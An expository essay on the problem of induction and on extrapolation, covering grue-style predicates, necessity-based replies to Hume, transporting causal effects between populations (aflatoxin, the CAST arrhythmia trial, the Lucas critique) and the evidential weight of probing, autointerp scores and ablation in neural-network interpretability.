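Goodman's "grue" argument applies to hidden structure as well as to colour. Emerald and aquamarine are both varieties of the mineral beryl. Chromium makes emerald green, and iron makes aquamarine blue. Suppose chromium colours every stone found so far in a beryl mine. Call a stone "chromiron" if it is examined before a future time t and coloured by chromium, or if it is not examined before t and is coloured by iron. Every stone found so far is then chromiron. If all the stones in the mine are chromiron, any stone first examined after t will be blue.

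The same argument applies to the link between the metal and the colour. Every measurement so far fits both the rule that chromium makes beryl green and the rule that it makes beryl green until t and blue afterwards. By ordinary standards, a physicist can reasonably object that the date has no effect on how the electrons in chromium absorb light, but all the evidence about electrons also comes from before t. Someone could write a rule for electrons that changes at t, and another for whatever explains the behaviour of electrons.

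Preferring the simpler theory does not end the regress, because a theory's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Scorzato argues that the same problem affects the advice to prefer theories with fewer types of entity, because a theorist can always define one new type that covers all the old ones. In his own proposal, which ties simplicity to direct measurement, he tries to describe how scientists choose between theories that fit the same data. He does not claim that the chosen theories are likely to succeed in future, because he thinks that asking for such a guarantee brings back Hume's problem.

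### Inference to the best explanation

Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, held that people who generalise from observed cases are really inferring whatever would best explain those cases. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, quotes Harman's suggestions that one explanation may be better than another because it is simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or because it explains more. By these standards chromium looks like a better explanation than chromiron, whose definition includes an arbitrary date. But a speaker who grew up with "chromiron" would find the date in the definition of "chromium", just as Goodman's imaginary speaker would find it in the definition of "green".

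Roger White defends a further standard, stability, in *Explanation as a Guide to Induction* (2005). Roughly, an explanation is stable if it implies that what it explains could not easily have turned out otherwise. A two-headed coin is a stable explanation of twenty heads in a row, but luck with a fair coin is not, because a slightly different flick would have ended the run.

Stability counts against the chromiron hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, iron already colours all the stones that nobody will examine before t, and the miners have missed every one of them by luck. They might well have found a blue stone if they had dug a different tunnel, whereas if chromium colours all the stones, they would have found green ones wherever they dug. This test improves on counting words in definitions because it depends on what would have happened in the mine, not on how anyone describes it.

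However, stability is consistent with the rule that chromium makes beryl green until time t and blue afterwards. If that rule is true, every tunnel would have yielded green stones up to t, so the miners' record was not due to luck.

A sceptic can also ask why the best explanation should be true. Answering that inferring the best explanation has worked well so far doesn't help, since that is another induction. Adding that the method's reliability is the best explanation of its success uses the method to justify itself. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* borrows an example from the philosopher Igor Douven to show how little such an argument proves. In the example, scientists always infer the worst explanation, and their theories nearly always fail. The reliability of their method would be a terrible explanation of those failures, so by their own reasoning they should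 conclude that the method is reliable.

### Necessary connections that might expire

The philosopher David Armstrong tried to answer Hume by arguing that a law of nature is a relation of necessity between two properties, rather than just a regularity. If being an electron necessitates repelling other electrons, then it is no accident that electrons do so. Beebee (2011) sets out and criticises Armstrong's argument in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*.

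Armstrong's argument has two steps. First, all observed electrons have repelled one another, and the best explanation is that electrons must repel one another. Second, if they must, then all electrons do, including those nobody has observed. Armstrong thought that people who regard a law as a mere regularity cannot take the first step. On their view, the law that all electrons repel one another only combines the observed cases with the unobserved ones, and neither group explains why the observed electrons repelled one another.

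Beebee limits the dispute to fundamental regularities, because many other regularities have ordinary explanations. We can explain why emus do not fly by comparing their weight with their wing size, without mentioning necessity. Armstrong's proposal therefore matters only for regularities that no mechanism explains.

She grants, for the sake of argument, that necessity would best explain why all electrons repel one another at all times. But we have observed only that electrons have done so up to now. An equally good explanation is that they have had to do so up to now, which implies nothing about tomorrow. Armstrong could get from "so far" to "always" only by using the kind of inference he was trying to justify.

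Armstrong held that the necessary connection between two properties might not have existed. He also allowed for "cosmic epochs", periods with different laws. He therefore could not easily claim that such a connection can never end, although another believer in necessity might.

Simplicity does not clearly favour permanent necessity either. A law that expires next Tuesday seems more complicated than one that never expires, but the claim that electrons have had to repel one another so far specifies no expiry date. Beebee compares this claim to explaining a football team's failure to score by the absence of an injured striker, which is no worse an explanation for leaving open when he will return.

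John Foster, another defender of necessity, argued in 2004 that a law limited to one period would be more mysterious than a permanent one, because nothing would explain why a particular moment mattered. Beebee replies that a sudden change seems mysterious only to people who already expect the future to resemble the past. Foster seems right about how scientists judge theories, and a physicist who proposed a law that held only until a certain date would need a reason for it. But Hume's sceptic asks what justifies judging theories that way.

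*On Induction* (2013) defends Armstrong's solution to the problem of induction, arguing that it survives even if time-limited necessity explains the observations equally well. Psillos argues in *Induction and Natural Necessities* (2017) that positing necessary connections does not solve the problem.

Brian Ellis's version of the reply relies on kinds. He held that part of what makes something an electron is its disposition to repel other electrons. A particle without that disposition would not be an electron, so electrons cannot lose it. This makes the prediction about electrons certain, but Beebee asks how anyone knows that the next particle is an electron and not a "schmelectron", an unfamiliar particle that behaves quite differently. Ellis's theory also does not guarantee that there will be any electrons tomorrow.

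Two minerals with different structures share the familiar properties of jade, so Beebee's question is not always far-fetched. A chemist can tell which mineral a stone is by analysing it. But no analysis could prove to a sceptic's satisfaction that a particle is an electron in Ellis's sense, because being one includes repelling other electrons in the future.

### Local facts instead of a general rule

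Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, argues that each induction depends on facts about its own subject. He denies that there is a general rule, such as "expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones", of the kind many replies to Hume try to justify. A chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth at 271 °C can infer that other samples will melt at that temperature, because samples of one element generally share such properties. No similar fact supports inferring the melting point of all wax from a few candles, because "wax" is a loose name for many mixtures.

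The word "generally" matters in the bismuth example because some elements have more than one form, and the forms can melt at different temperatures. White phosphorus melts at 44 °C, while red phosphorus is still solid at 200 °C. The chemist takes the risk that bismuth has another form with a different melting point, so the argument is still an induction even after the chemist states the fact that supports it.

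This resembles Kornblith's view that real kinds make induction reliable, but Norton allows facts of any sort to do so. For bismuth, hidden structure in turn supports the fact about elements, because different samples normally consist of the same type of atom in the same arrangement.

The evidence for that claim came from inductions in chemistry and physics, which relied on other facts. Norton accepts this regress but thinks it is harmless. If we justify one general rule by another, we soon run out of rules, whereas we can trace the support for a fact about bismuth through ordinary scientific findings.

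His example of such a tour starts from the claim that no perpetual motion machine can work, because energy is conserved. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries. Each time, a capacity for work that disappeared in one form reappeared in another. Separate experiments supported each case. An engineer can therefore reject an untried design for a perpetual motion machine without building it.

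Several philosophers, including Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, have objected that if we trace the evidence back far enough, we should reach a few particular observations and no general fact that would let us infer anything beyond them. Norton replies that scientists can adopt a general fact as a hypothesis, use it in further inductions and look for evidence for it later. The facts of a mature science then support one another in many directions. He compares such a science to an arch, whose stones hold one another up once they are all in place.

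Mutual support does not seem to be enough to answer Hume. If we added "so far" to every fact in the arch, the facts would support one another just as well, and they would imply nothing about tomorrow. Norton argues that further evidence breaks ties between rival sets of facts, but no evidence from before t can break the tie between the original facts and their "so far" versions. But he claims only to defeat the argument that demands a justification for a universal rule, not to remove every doubt about induction.

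Norton's account is more useful for comparing inductions. A few samples of bismuth support a generalization about all bismuth better than a few candles support one about all wax, because chemists know something about bismuth that is not true of wax. Hume's doubt applies equally to both inferences, so it cannot explain why one is better.

### Two rules and an internal sign

A small probability calculation can make such a comparison exact. Bayes's rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

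new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Norton argues that reasoning by probabilities does not escape Hume's problem of induction either, because the attempts to justify it are circular. But someone who already accepts probabilities can use the rule to compare kinds of evidence.

Suppose a factory makes sealed calculators that use the two formulas of Ebtekar and colleagues, which agree at 4, 8 and 11. Half of them follow rule A and display whatever number the user enters. The other half follow rule B, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19. If a tester enters only 4, 8 and 11, each correct answer has probability 1 under either rule, so it multiplies the odds by 1. After 1,000 passed tests the odds are still even. (The same is true of chromium and chromiron. No number of stones examined before t will change the odds between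 them, so anyone who favours chromium must have favoured it from the beginning.)

Suppose the tester opens the case and finds a red wire. Of the calculators that follow rule A, 80 per cent have a red wire, compared with 20 per cent of those that follow rule B. In a batch of 1,000 split evenly between the two rules, 400 calculators have rule A and a red wire, and 100 have rule B and a red wire. Finding the wire therefore raises the probability that this calculator follows rule A to 400/500, or 0.8, which the 1,000 tests could not do.

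How reliable that 0.8 is for a new kind of calculator depends on where the 80 and the 20 came from. Somebody may have opened a sample of calculators, entered numbers at which the rules differ, such as 0, and counted the red wires. The figures would then record an observed correlation like any other, except that one of the properties is inside the calculator. The correlation might have arisen because the factory built most of its rule A calculators in a month when it had bought red wire.

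A second factory may have bought its wire differently. If it uses red wire equally often for both rules, a red wire leaves the two rules equally likely. If its percentages are the reverse of the first factory's, a red wire lowers the probability of rule A to 0.2. If the tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the first factory's percentages hold at the second, and that otherwise half the calculators with each rule have red wires, the probability of rule A is 0.65. To do better, the tester would have to sample calculators from the second factory and enter numbers at which the rules differ, which means observing the behaviour that the wire was supposed to predict.

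The same percentages could instead come from a derivation, which works out a system's behaviour from its parts and their connections. Suppose the factory uses only two designs. In one, the number goes straight from the keys to the display, so the calculator follows rule A. In the other, the circuit subtracts 4, 8 and 11 from the number, multiplies the three results and adds the product to the original number, so the calculator follows rule B. A scanner can detect the multiplier through the case but is wrong one time in five, so it reports no multiplier in 80 per cent of the calculators that follow rule A and 20 per cent of those that follow rule B. A report of no multiplier raises the probability of rule A to 0.8, as the red wire did.

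The remaining doubt is about the scan, since the tester already knows what each design does. At 5, for example, the design with the multiplier computes 1 × (−3) × (−6) = 18 and adds 5 to get 23, which leaves a remainder of 4. The other design displays 5. The tester can work this out even if nobody has entered 5 on either kind of calculator. Repeating the scan can reduce the doubt, whereas looking at the same red wire again adds no evidence. If the scan's errors are independent, a second report of no multiplier raises the odds that there is none to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

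The derivation better supports a prediction about the second factory because it does not depend on how often particular parts and rules occurred together in the first factory's calculators. The tester can open a single calculator there, trace the path from the keys to the display and work out what it will show at 5. This works even if that calculator is the only one of its kind. The scanner's error rate might be different for the new calculators, but the tester could measure it on clocks or radios whose parts are already known.

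Tracing only part of the path could still mislead a tester. A calculator at the second factory might follow rule B by storing its 19 answers in a table, with no multiplier. A tester who inferred from the missing multiplier that the calculator followed rule A would be wrong. That inference was safe at the first factory only because the factory used just two designs. A tester who traced the whole path would find the table and could read off its answer for 5.

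Even a complete derivation relies on experience. Hume observed that geometry can give the right dimensions for the parts of a machine, but only experience can reveal the laws of motion the machine obeys. Engineers can likewise use arithmetic to work out what a circuit will display if its transistors switch as they should, but they had to learn by experiment how transistors behave. The evidence about red wires comes from one factory, while the evidence about transistors comes from vast numbers of devices in many conditions, including some in which the devices fail. An engineer would not rely on arithmetic to predict what an ordinary calculator will display in an oven at 250 °C.

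## When a mechanism carries over to a new case

A tester who has traced the whole path from input to output in a new calculator can predict its answers without relying on evidence from older ones. Researchers who study people can rarely trace a mechanism so completely. Toxicologists cannot ethically give volunteers a suspected poison, so they test it on animals and then judge whether people would react the same way. Economists who have tried a policy in one town have to make a similar judgement about the next. Knowing the mechanism in the first population helps them only if the second has a similar one, and they often cannot trace the mechanism in the second.

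*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes three levels at which populations can differ. They may have different amounts of something that alters the effect. For example, if smaller classes help pupils more when the teaching is good, a district with weaker teachers will gain less from them. Such a factor may also have a stronger or weaker influence, or work in the opposite direction. Extra tuition may help pupils get more out of school in one country but hold them back in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Finally, the causal link may be missing. A diet without vitamin C causes scurvy in people but not in rats, which make their own.

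### Rats, mice and people

Aflatoxins are poisons that moulds produce on stored food such as peanuts and maize. In experiments they caused liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. Liver cancer was more common in people who had eaten aflatoxins. However, many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer, so the correlation did not show whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

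The philosopher Daniel Steel used this case in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) to explain a method he named comparative process tracing. Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, quotes its account of the research.

1. **Work out the mechanism in the animal.** Enzymes in a rat's liver convert aflatoxin into a reactive product, and a second group of enzymes can neutralise that product. Whatever they miss binds to DNA and forms lumps called adducts. Cells with adducts suffer unusually many mutations of one particular type. Researchers found such mutations in cancer-promoting genes of rats that had eaten aflatoxin, but not in rats that had eaten none.
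2. **Find the stages where the species are likely to differ in a way that matters.** Metabolism is an obvious candidate, because the way a body processes a compound often determines whether the compound causes cancer.
3. **Compare the species at those stages.** The most useful stages come late in the process, at a bottleneck through which any effect on the outcome has to pass.
4. **Extrapolate from the animal that matches.** If neither animal matches, the research gives little reason to expect the same result in people.

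The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three species, though faster in mice. In the second stage, mice neutralised the reactive product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the type of mutation that researchers had seen in rats. Steel concluded that the rat was the better model.

The comparison had to include the second stage, because a toxicologist who knew only about the first might have expected mice to be in more danger than rats.

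A late bottleneck is useful because any earlier difference that matters will show up there. Suppose aflatoxin can cause cancer only by forming adducts. If exposure produces adducts in people as it does in rats, then no earlier step in people has blocked the effect, and researchers don't need to examine each earlier reaction.

The method can also indicate roughly how large an effect will be. The human cells formed more adducts than the rats' cells did, which suggests that the effect in people may be at least as large as in rats. But Trott points out that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so the difference may come from those conditions rather than the species.

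### The extrapolator's circle

Steel also called the main difficulty for any method of this sort the extrapolator's circle. We extrapolate from rats because we cannot learn enough by studying people directly. But we are entitled to extrapolate only if rats and people have similar mechanisms, and to establish that, we seem to need the knowledge of people that we lack. Suppose aflatoxin causes adducts in rats and adducts cause cancer. If researchers confirm both links in people, they have shown that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, and they no longer need the evidence from rats. In 1996 the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks used this kind of argument against relying on animal experiments.

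One response is to assume that the mechanisms match unless there is reason to think otherwise. Steel called this simple induction and found it unsatisfactory. Researchers who know less about two species will be aware of fewer differences between them, so the rule would make it easiest to extrapolate when they know least.

Steel replied that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In the aflatoxin case, researchers could study the early stages in human cells, but they could not deliberately expose people and watch tumours develop. Evidence about the later stages came from the rats. Neither body of evidence alone would have justified the conclusion, so the extrapolation was not redundant.

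Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned, with some reason, whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. To know that adducts are a bottleneck in people, researchers have to know that aflatoxin has no other way of causing or preventing human cancer. They also have to assume that human adducts lead to tumours as rat adducts do, although people might repair damaged DNA more effectively. Still, these assumptions are much narrower than assuming that people are like rats, and biologists can look for evidence against each one.

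Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, include the circle among four problems that they think people often overlook. Another is that findings about a mechanism from tightly controlled laboratory conditions may not apply elsewhere. This is a particular concern when the human evidence comes from cells in a dish.

Khosrowi's main objection concerns predictions about things that have never happened in the target population. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, and the question was whether one had caused the other. Policy researchers usually want to know what will happen if they do something new. Suppose free insecticide-treated bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a charity is considering giving them out in another. The nets work only if people hang them up, and in some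 places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in the second region has ever had a net, researchers can't learn from existing behaviour there how many people will hang one up. The charity could hand out some nets to find out, but it would then be repeating the experiment rather than extrapolating from the first one.

To learn something without a full trial, Khosrowi suggests exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide and asking residents what they would do with a net. People may misjudge their future behaviour, or say whatever will get them a free net. Their answers also aren't enough to predict how far malaria will fall. But if most families in a fishing village say they would use the nets to catch fish, the charity has good reason not to expect the same result as in the first region.

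### Reweighting an effect for a new population

If two populations differ only in how common some characteristic is, arithmetic can correct for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. They call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population, where they can only observe, by combining those observations with data from the population where they ran the experiment. In the simplest case the formula is

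P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every value of z

Here x is a treatment, y is an outcome and z is a characteristic such as age. The "do" means experimenters assigned the treatment rather than recording who chose to take it. An asterisk marks the new population. In words, we multiply the probability of the outcome at each value of z in the experiment by the share of the new population with that value, then add up the results.

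Suppose a drug is tested on patients who differ in whether they have a certain enzyme. Of those who take the drug, 80 per cent recover if they have the enzyme and 30 per cent recover if they do not. Ninety per cent of the trial population has the enzyme, compared with 20 per cent of a new population. The recovery rates are

- trial population: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
- new population: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

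If 30 per cent of patients would recover without treatment, whether or not they have the enzyme, the drug raises recovery by 45 percentage points in the trial population but by only 10 in the new one. A doctor who applied the trial's overall result to the new population would badly overestimate the benefit.

The calculation is correct only if the rates of 0.8 and 0.3 are the same in both populations. They can differ for codeine, which relieves pain mainly after the body converts it into morphine. People who lack a working version of the enzyme CYP2D6 convert very little, and the antidepressant paroxetine blocks this enzyme. In a clinic where many patients take paroxetine, a genetic test would still identify carriers of a working version, but codeine would do less for them than it did for carriers in a trial that excluded paroxetine. A doctor would need to know the mechanism, not just that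 carriers had responded well, to have a reason to ask about antidepressants.

Pearl and Bareinboim give an example, involving Los Angeles and New York, in which the same survey data lead to different answers. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a treatment works for 60 per cent of people under 40 and 20 per cent of people over 40, and half the people in Los Angeles are over 40. The experimenters there record language skills instead of age. Everyone over 40 has good language skills and nobody younger does, so the experimenters find that the treatment works for 20 per cent of people with good skills, 60 per cent of the others and 40 per cent overall.

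A survey then finds that 80 per cent of New Yorkers have good language skills. The formula predicts a success rate of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. This is right if New Yorkers are older, with 80 per cent of them over 40 and the same link between age and skills. If New Yorkers are instead the same ages as people in Los Angeles but learn language earlier, the success rate would be 0.40, as it was in Los Angeles, because language skills have no effect on the treatment. The survey results fit both explanations, so predicting the success rate requires knowing why the cities differ.

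Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They add a square pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, and assume that the other variables' mechanisms are the same in both. Formal rules then determine whether the data and these assumptions are enough to calculate the effect. If every variable has a square, the experiment in the first population doesn't help.

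The diagram makes the assumptions explicit but provides no evidence for them. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that placing the squares takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population. Khosrowi argues that this brings back the circle, because checking that a factor has the same influence in the new population may require an experiment there. Even so, it helps a doctor to know that a prediction depends on whether carriers respond equally well in both places, because that gives the doctor something to investigate. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend the same framework for claims about neural networks, along with Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels.

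The simple formula also fails when the treatment changes z. Doctors often judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as cholesterol that stands in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe, such as heart disease. A drug that lowers cholesterol changes how many patients have each cholesterol level, so the old shares are the wrong weights. Under certain assumptions, the correct weights are the shares among people in the new population who take the drug. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for this case still uses the rate of heart disease at each cholesterol level among people on that drug, because the drug may affect the heart in other ways. A different drug could lower cholesterol just as much but affect the heart quite differently.

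### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

This kind of reasoning failed famously with patients who had survived a heart attack. Many had extra heartbeats that started in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients were more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts that doctors therefore expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths, and prescribed them without verified evidence that they did.

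The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this reasoning. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 clinical centres began assigning patients in June 1987. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient and kept only those in whom the drugs had the intended immediate effect of suppressing extra heartbeats. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which.

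The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many of the patients taking them had died. The later report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients over an average of ten months and divides the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
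| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 per cent of the patients on either drug died, compared with 3.5 per cent of those on placebo. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from them. A third drug, moricizine, remained in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators stopped testing it as well because of excess deaths.

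The 1991 report described the mechanism behind the extra deaths as unknown. Cardiologists now have a plausible account, set out in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026). Flecainide blocks the sodium channels that start the electrical signal for each beat, so the signal spreads more slowly. The signal is already slow and uneven in heart muscle that is short of blood, and slowing it further can block it in one place while it continues in another. It may then circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. Differences among the patients in CAST support this account. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after one type of heart attack, which often leaves living muscle short of blood, but by only 1.7 after another.

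Doctors before CAST knew a good deal about the electrical mechanism of the heart, and they found their explanation convincing enough to treat patients based on it. But they knew only that extra beats were associated with sudden death, not that the beats caused it. The drugs could also affect the heart in ways unrelated to suppressing extra beats, so the beats were not a bottleneck in Steel's sense. People who know part of a mechanism may not realise how much is missing.

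Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors later made the opposite mistake by extending CAST's result too far. The trial's patients had all had heart attacks, most of them within the previous 30 days, and many had weakened hearts and untreated blocked arteries. Doctors still came to avoid flecainide in patients with many other heart conditions. The account of how the drug kills suggests that it should be less dangerous in patients whose heart muscle has a good blood supply.

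Later records are partly consistent with this. In an Emory analysis of 3,445 patients on drugs of flecainide's class, those with obstructed coronary arteries did worse than similar patients on another drug, sotalol. Selected patients whose arteries were diseased but not obstructed had no increase in deaths. But doctors chose which drug each patient received, and may have avoided giving flecainide to those most at risk. Karakasis and colleagues therefore treat the new evidence as a reason for further trials, not for changing practice.

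### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish causal claims in medicine, scientists "need the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies" (quoted in Howick 2011, *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*). A dependency here is statistical evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, such as a higher recovery rate among treated patients.

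Russo and Williamson argued that a correlation with no plausible mechanism behind it is probably misleading. Birth rates may be higher where there are more storks, but storks do not bring babies. They also cited the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the 1840s that fewer women died of fever after childbirth when doctors disinfected their hands. Many of his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because nobody yet had a germ theory to explain it. Another of their examples was Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which did not win full acceptance until researchers identified a mechanism.

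Howick draws the opposite lesson from these cases. Semmelweis was right, and many women died because doctors waited for an explanation. The history shows what scientists demanded, which may be more than they should have.

He also lists treatments that doctors accepted without knowing how they worked. People took aspirin for decades before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain. The mechanism of general anaesthesia is still not well understood, but it would be strange to deny that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness.

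Some of Howick's other examples prove less. A theory about bodily fluids supported bloodletting, as did the experience of doctors who had seen patients recover afterwards. Large observational studies supported hormone replacement therapy, as did a mechanism by which oestrogen was supposed to protect the heart. Then a randomised trial in 2002 suggested that the therapy did more harm than good, at least for women over 60. These cases show that both kinds of evidence together can mislead, but Russo and Williamson claimed that both are necessary, not that they are always enough.

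Williamson replied to Howick that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism connects cause and effect, not knowledge of what it is, and that a randomised trial can provide such evidence. This defends the thesis against the example of anaesthesia but greatly weakens it, because if a good trial can supply both kinds of evidence, then a good trial may be sufficient, as Howick already believed.

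The thesis is more attractive as a claim about extrapolation. A trial can establish that a drug works for the people in it even if nobody knows why. But doctors could not tell from the figure of 0.75, which came from a trial in which most patients had an enzyme, that the figure elsewhere will be 0.40. They could discover this without knowing the mechanism by running trials in other places. However, they need to know the mechanism to predict the result before running a trial in a new place, unless they can use some other pattern in the earlier results.

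Howick thinks mechanistic reasoning can be enough on its own if researchers have identified all the mechanisms that connect a treatment to its outcome, know how each responds to the treatment and allow for the complexity of the body. For instance, a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. From this and very little further biology, researchers could infer that radiotherapy should help these patients breathe. They still ran a trial, published in 2008, which found that it did.

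The earlier studies had tested all but one short mechanical step of the goitre argument. The argument for suppressing extra heartbeats required doctors to know everything that a sodium channel blocker would do to a damaged heart. Howick notes that even well-studied drugs can have surprising effects, and cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

### When a policy changes the correlation

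Workers and firms, unlike a patient's liver, react to news about policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that this undermines many predictions based on past correlations. The correlations in economic data depend partly on how people make decisions, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy, people may decide differently, and the old correlations may disappear. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

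The standard example is the Phillips curve. In 1958, the economist A. W. Phillips showed that wages in Britain had generally risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar pattern for prices, and some hoped that governments could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

A small model shows what may go wrong. Suppose workers agree their wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap compared with what firms can charge, so firms hire more people. Let

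unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. If people have always expected inflation of 2 per cent, then the historical record will fit the formula "unemployment = 8 − inflation" perfectly. A government that relied on this record might raise inflation to 5 per cent in the hope of reducing unemployment to 3 per cent. This would work at first. But once people came to expect 5 per cent, they would ask for higher wages and unemployment would return to 6 per cent. The correlation would have failed because the government tried to use it, while the relationship between unemployment and unexpected inflation would be unchanged.

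Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had used reasoning of this kind in 1967 and 1968 to predict that the apparent trade-off would not last. In the United States, inflation was about 2.9 per cent and unemployment 3.8 per cent in 1966. By 1971 both were higher, at about 4.4 and 5.9 per cent, and both rose further later in the decade. The later figures are a less clean test because the sharp rise in oil prices from 1973 also pushed up both, but the 1971 figures came before it. The mechanism supported the prediction even though most of the data available to Phelps and Friedman suggested that inflation and unemployment would move in opposite directions.

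Lucas advised building models from things that a policy would not change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms, and calculating how people would respond to the new policy. This helps only if the model describes people's decisions correctly. In 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared models of the American economy across changes in monetary policy and found that some models in which people look ahead were less stable than models based on past patterns, although the forward-looking models were supposed to be more stable. A wrong account of the mechanism can give worse predictions than a correlation, even when the correlation is likely to change.

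Steel discusses a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project would have made a correct account of the economy out of date. Landowners had needed labourers at harvest time, and had kept their loyalty with feasts, bonuses and lenient rents after bad harvests. The project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first both landowners and labourers earned more. But landowners now had to clear the first crop quickly to plant the second, and they found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers. Wages for poor villagers fell, and landowners had less reason to be generous. Someone who understood the old arrangement and assumed it would continue would have predicted a lasting benefit for the labourers. To predict what happened, they would have had to ask why landowners hired labourers, and whether they would still do so when they had to harvest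 quickly.

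## What an interpretability finding establishes about a network

Unlike toxicologists and economists, researchers who study a neural network can change any activation and repeat an experiment with identical results. This lets them directly test an account of what the network is doing, though some of these experiments establish much more than others.

### Reading information from activations

A probe can detect information in a network's activations even if the network never uses that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that networks encode grammatical properties they do not need for their task. Similarly, neuroscientists can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

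A written description of a feature is a similar kind of evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scores such descriptions in a typical way. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. Using only this description, it then predicts which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. Ten of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score over 100 randomly chosen neurons was 0.565 for a small ordinary network and 0.866 for a network that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. An ordinary network of the same width scored 0.667.

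A high automated interpretability score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that training produced anything interesting. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. In a control, they replaced the numbers that normally represent each word with new random numbers every time the word occurred.

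One hundred features from each autoencoder were scored. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

A random network can do this well because it still receives the same numbers whenever the same word occurs, so a feature can respond to that word. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting firm and in "Tony Stark". The language model described it as nouns for people or things with authority over something. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues therefore do not rule out that autoencoders find something of value in trained networks, but they conclude that an average score cannot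 show it. They recommend comparing every such result with a random network.

### Removing a component

Ablation provides stronger evidence. If removing an attention head changes the output, the network's answer depended on that head under the conditions of the test. Hu and colleagues call this dependence causal relevance and distinguish it from a causal role, the operation a component performs. For example, cutting a calculator's power cable stops it from multiplying, but the cable's role is to supply electricity.

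Experiments on zebra finches show how misleading an ablation can be. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that receive signals from the region, so its immediate effect exaggerated the region's own contribution.

Neural networks can also compensate for damage within a single run. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components sometimes compensate for part of its lost contribution, by an amount that varies between inputs. A small effect from ablation therefore does not prove that the head was doing little.

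To establish a component's role, researchers have to say what operation they think it performs and work out what else should follow. For example, if an attention head carries only whether the subject is plural, patching its output from a singular sentence into a plural one should make the verb singular without changing what the sentence is about.

The distinction between relevance and role belongs to a set of five principles that Hu and colleagues drew from neuroscience:

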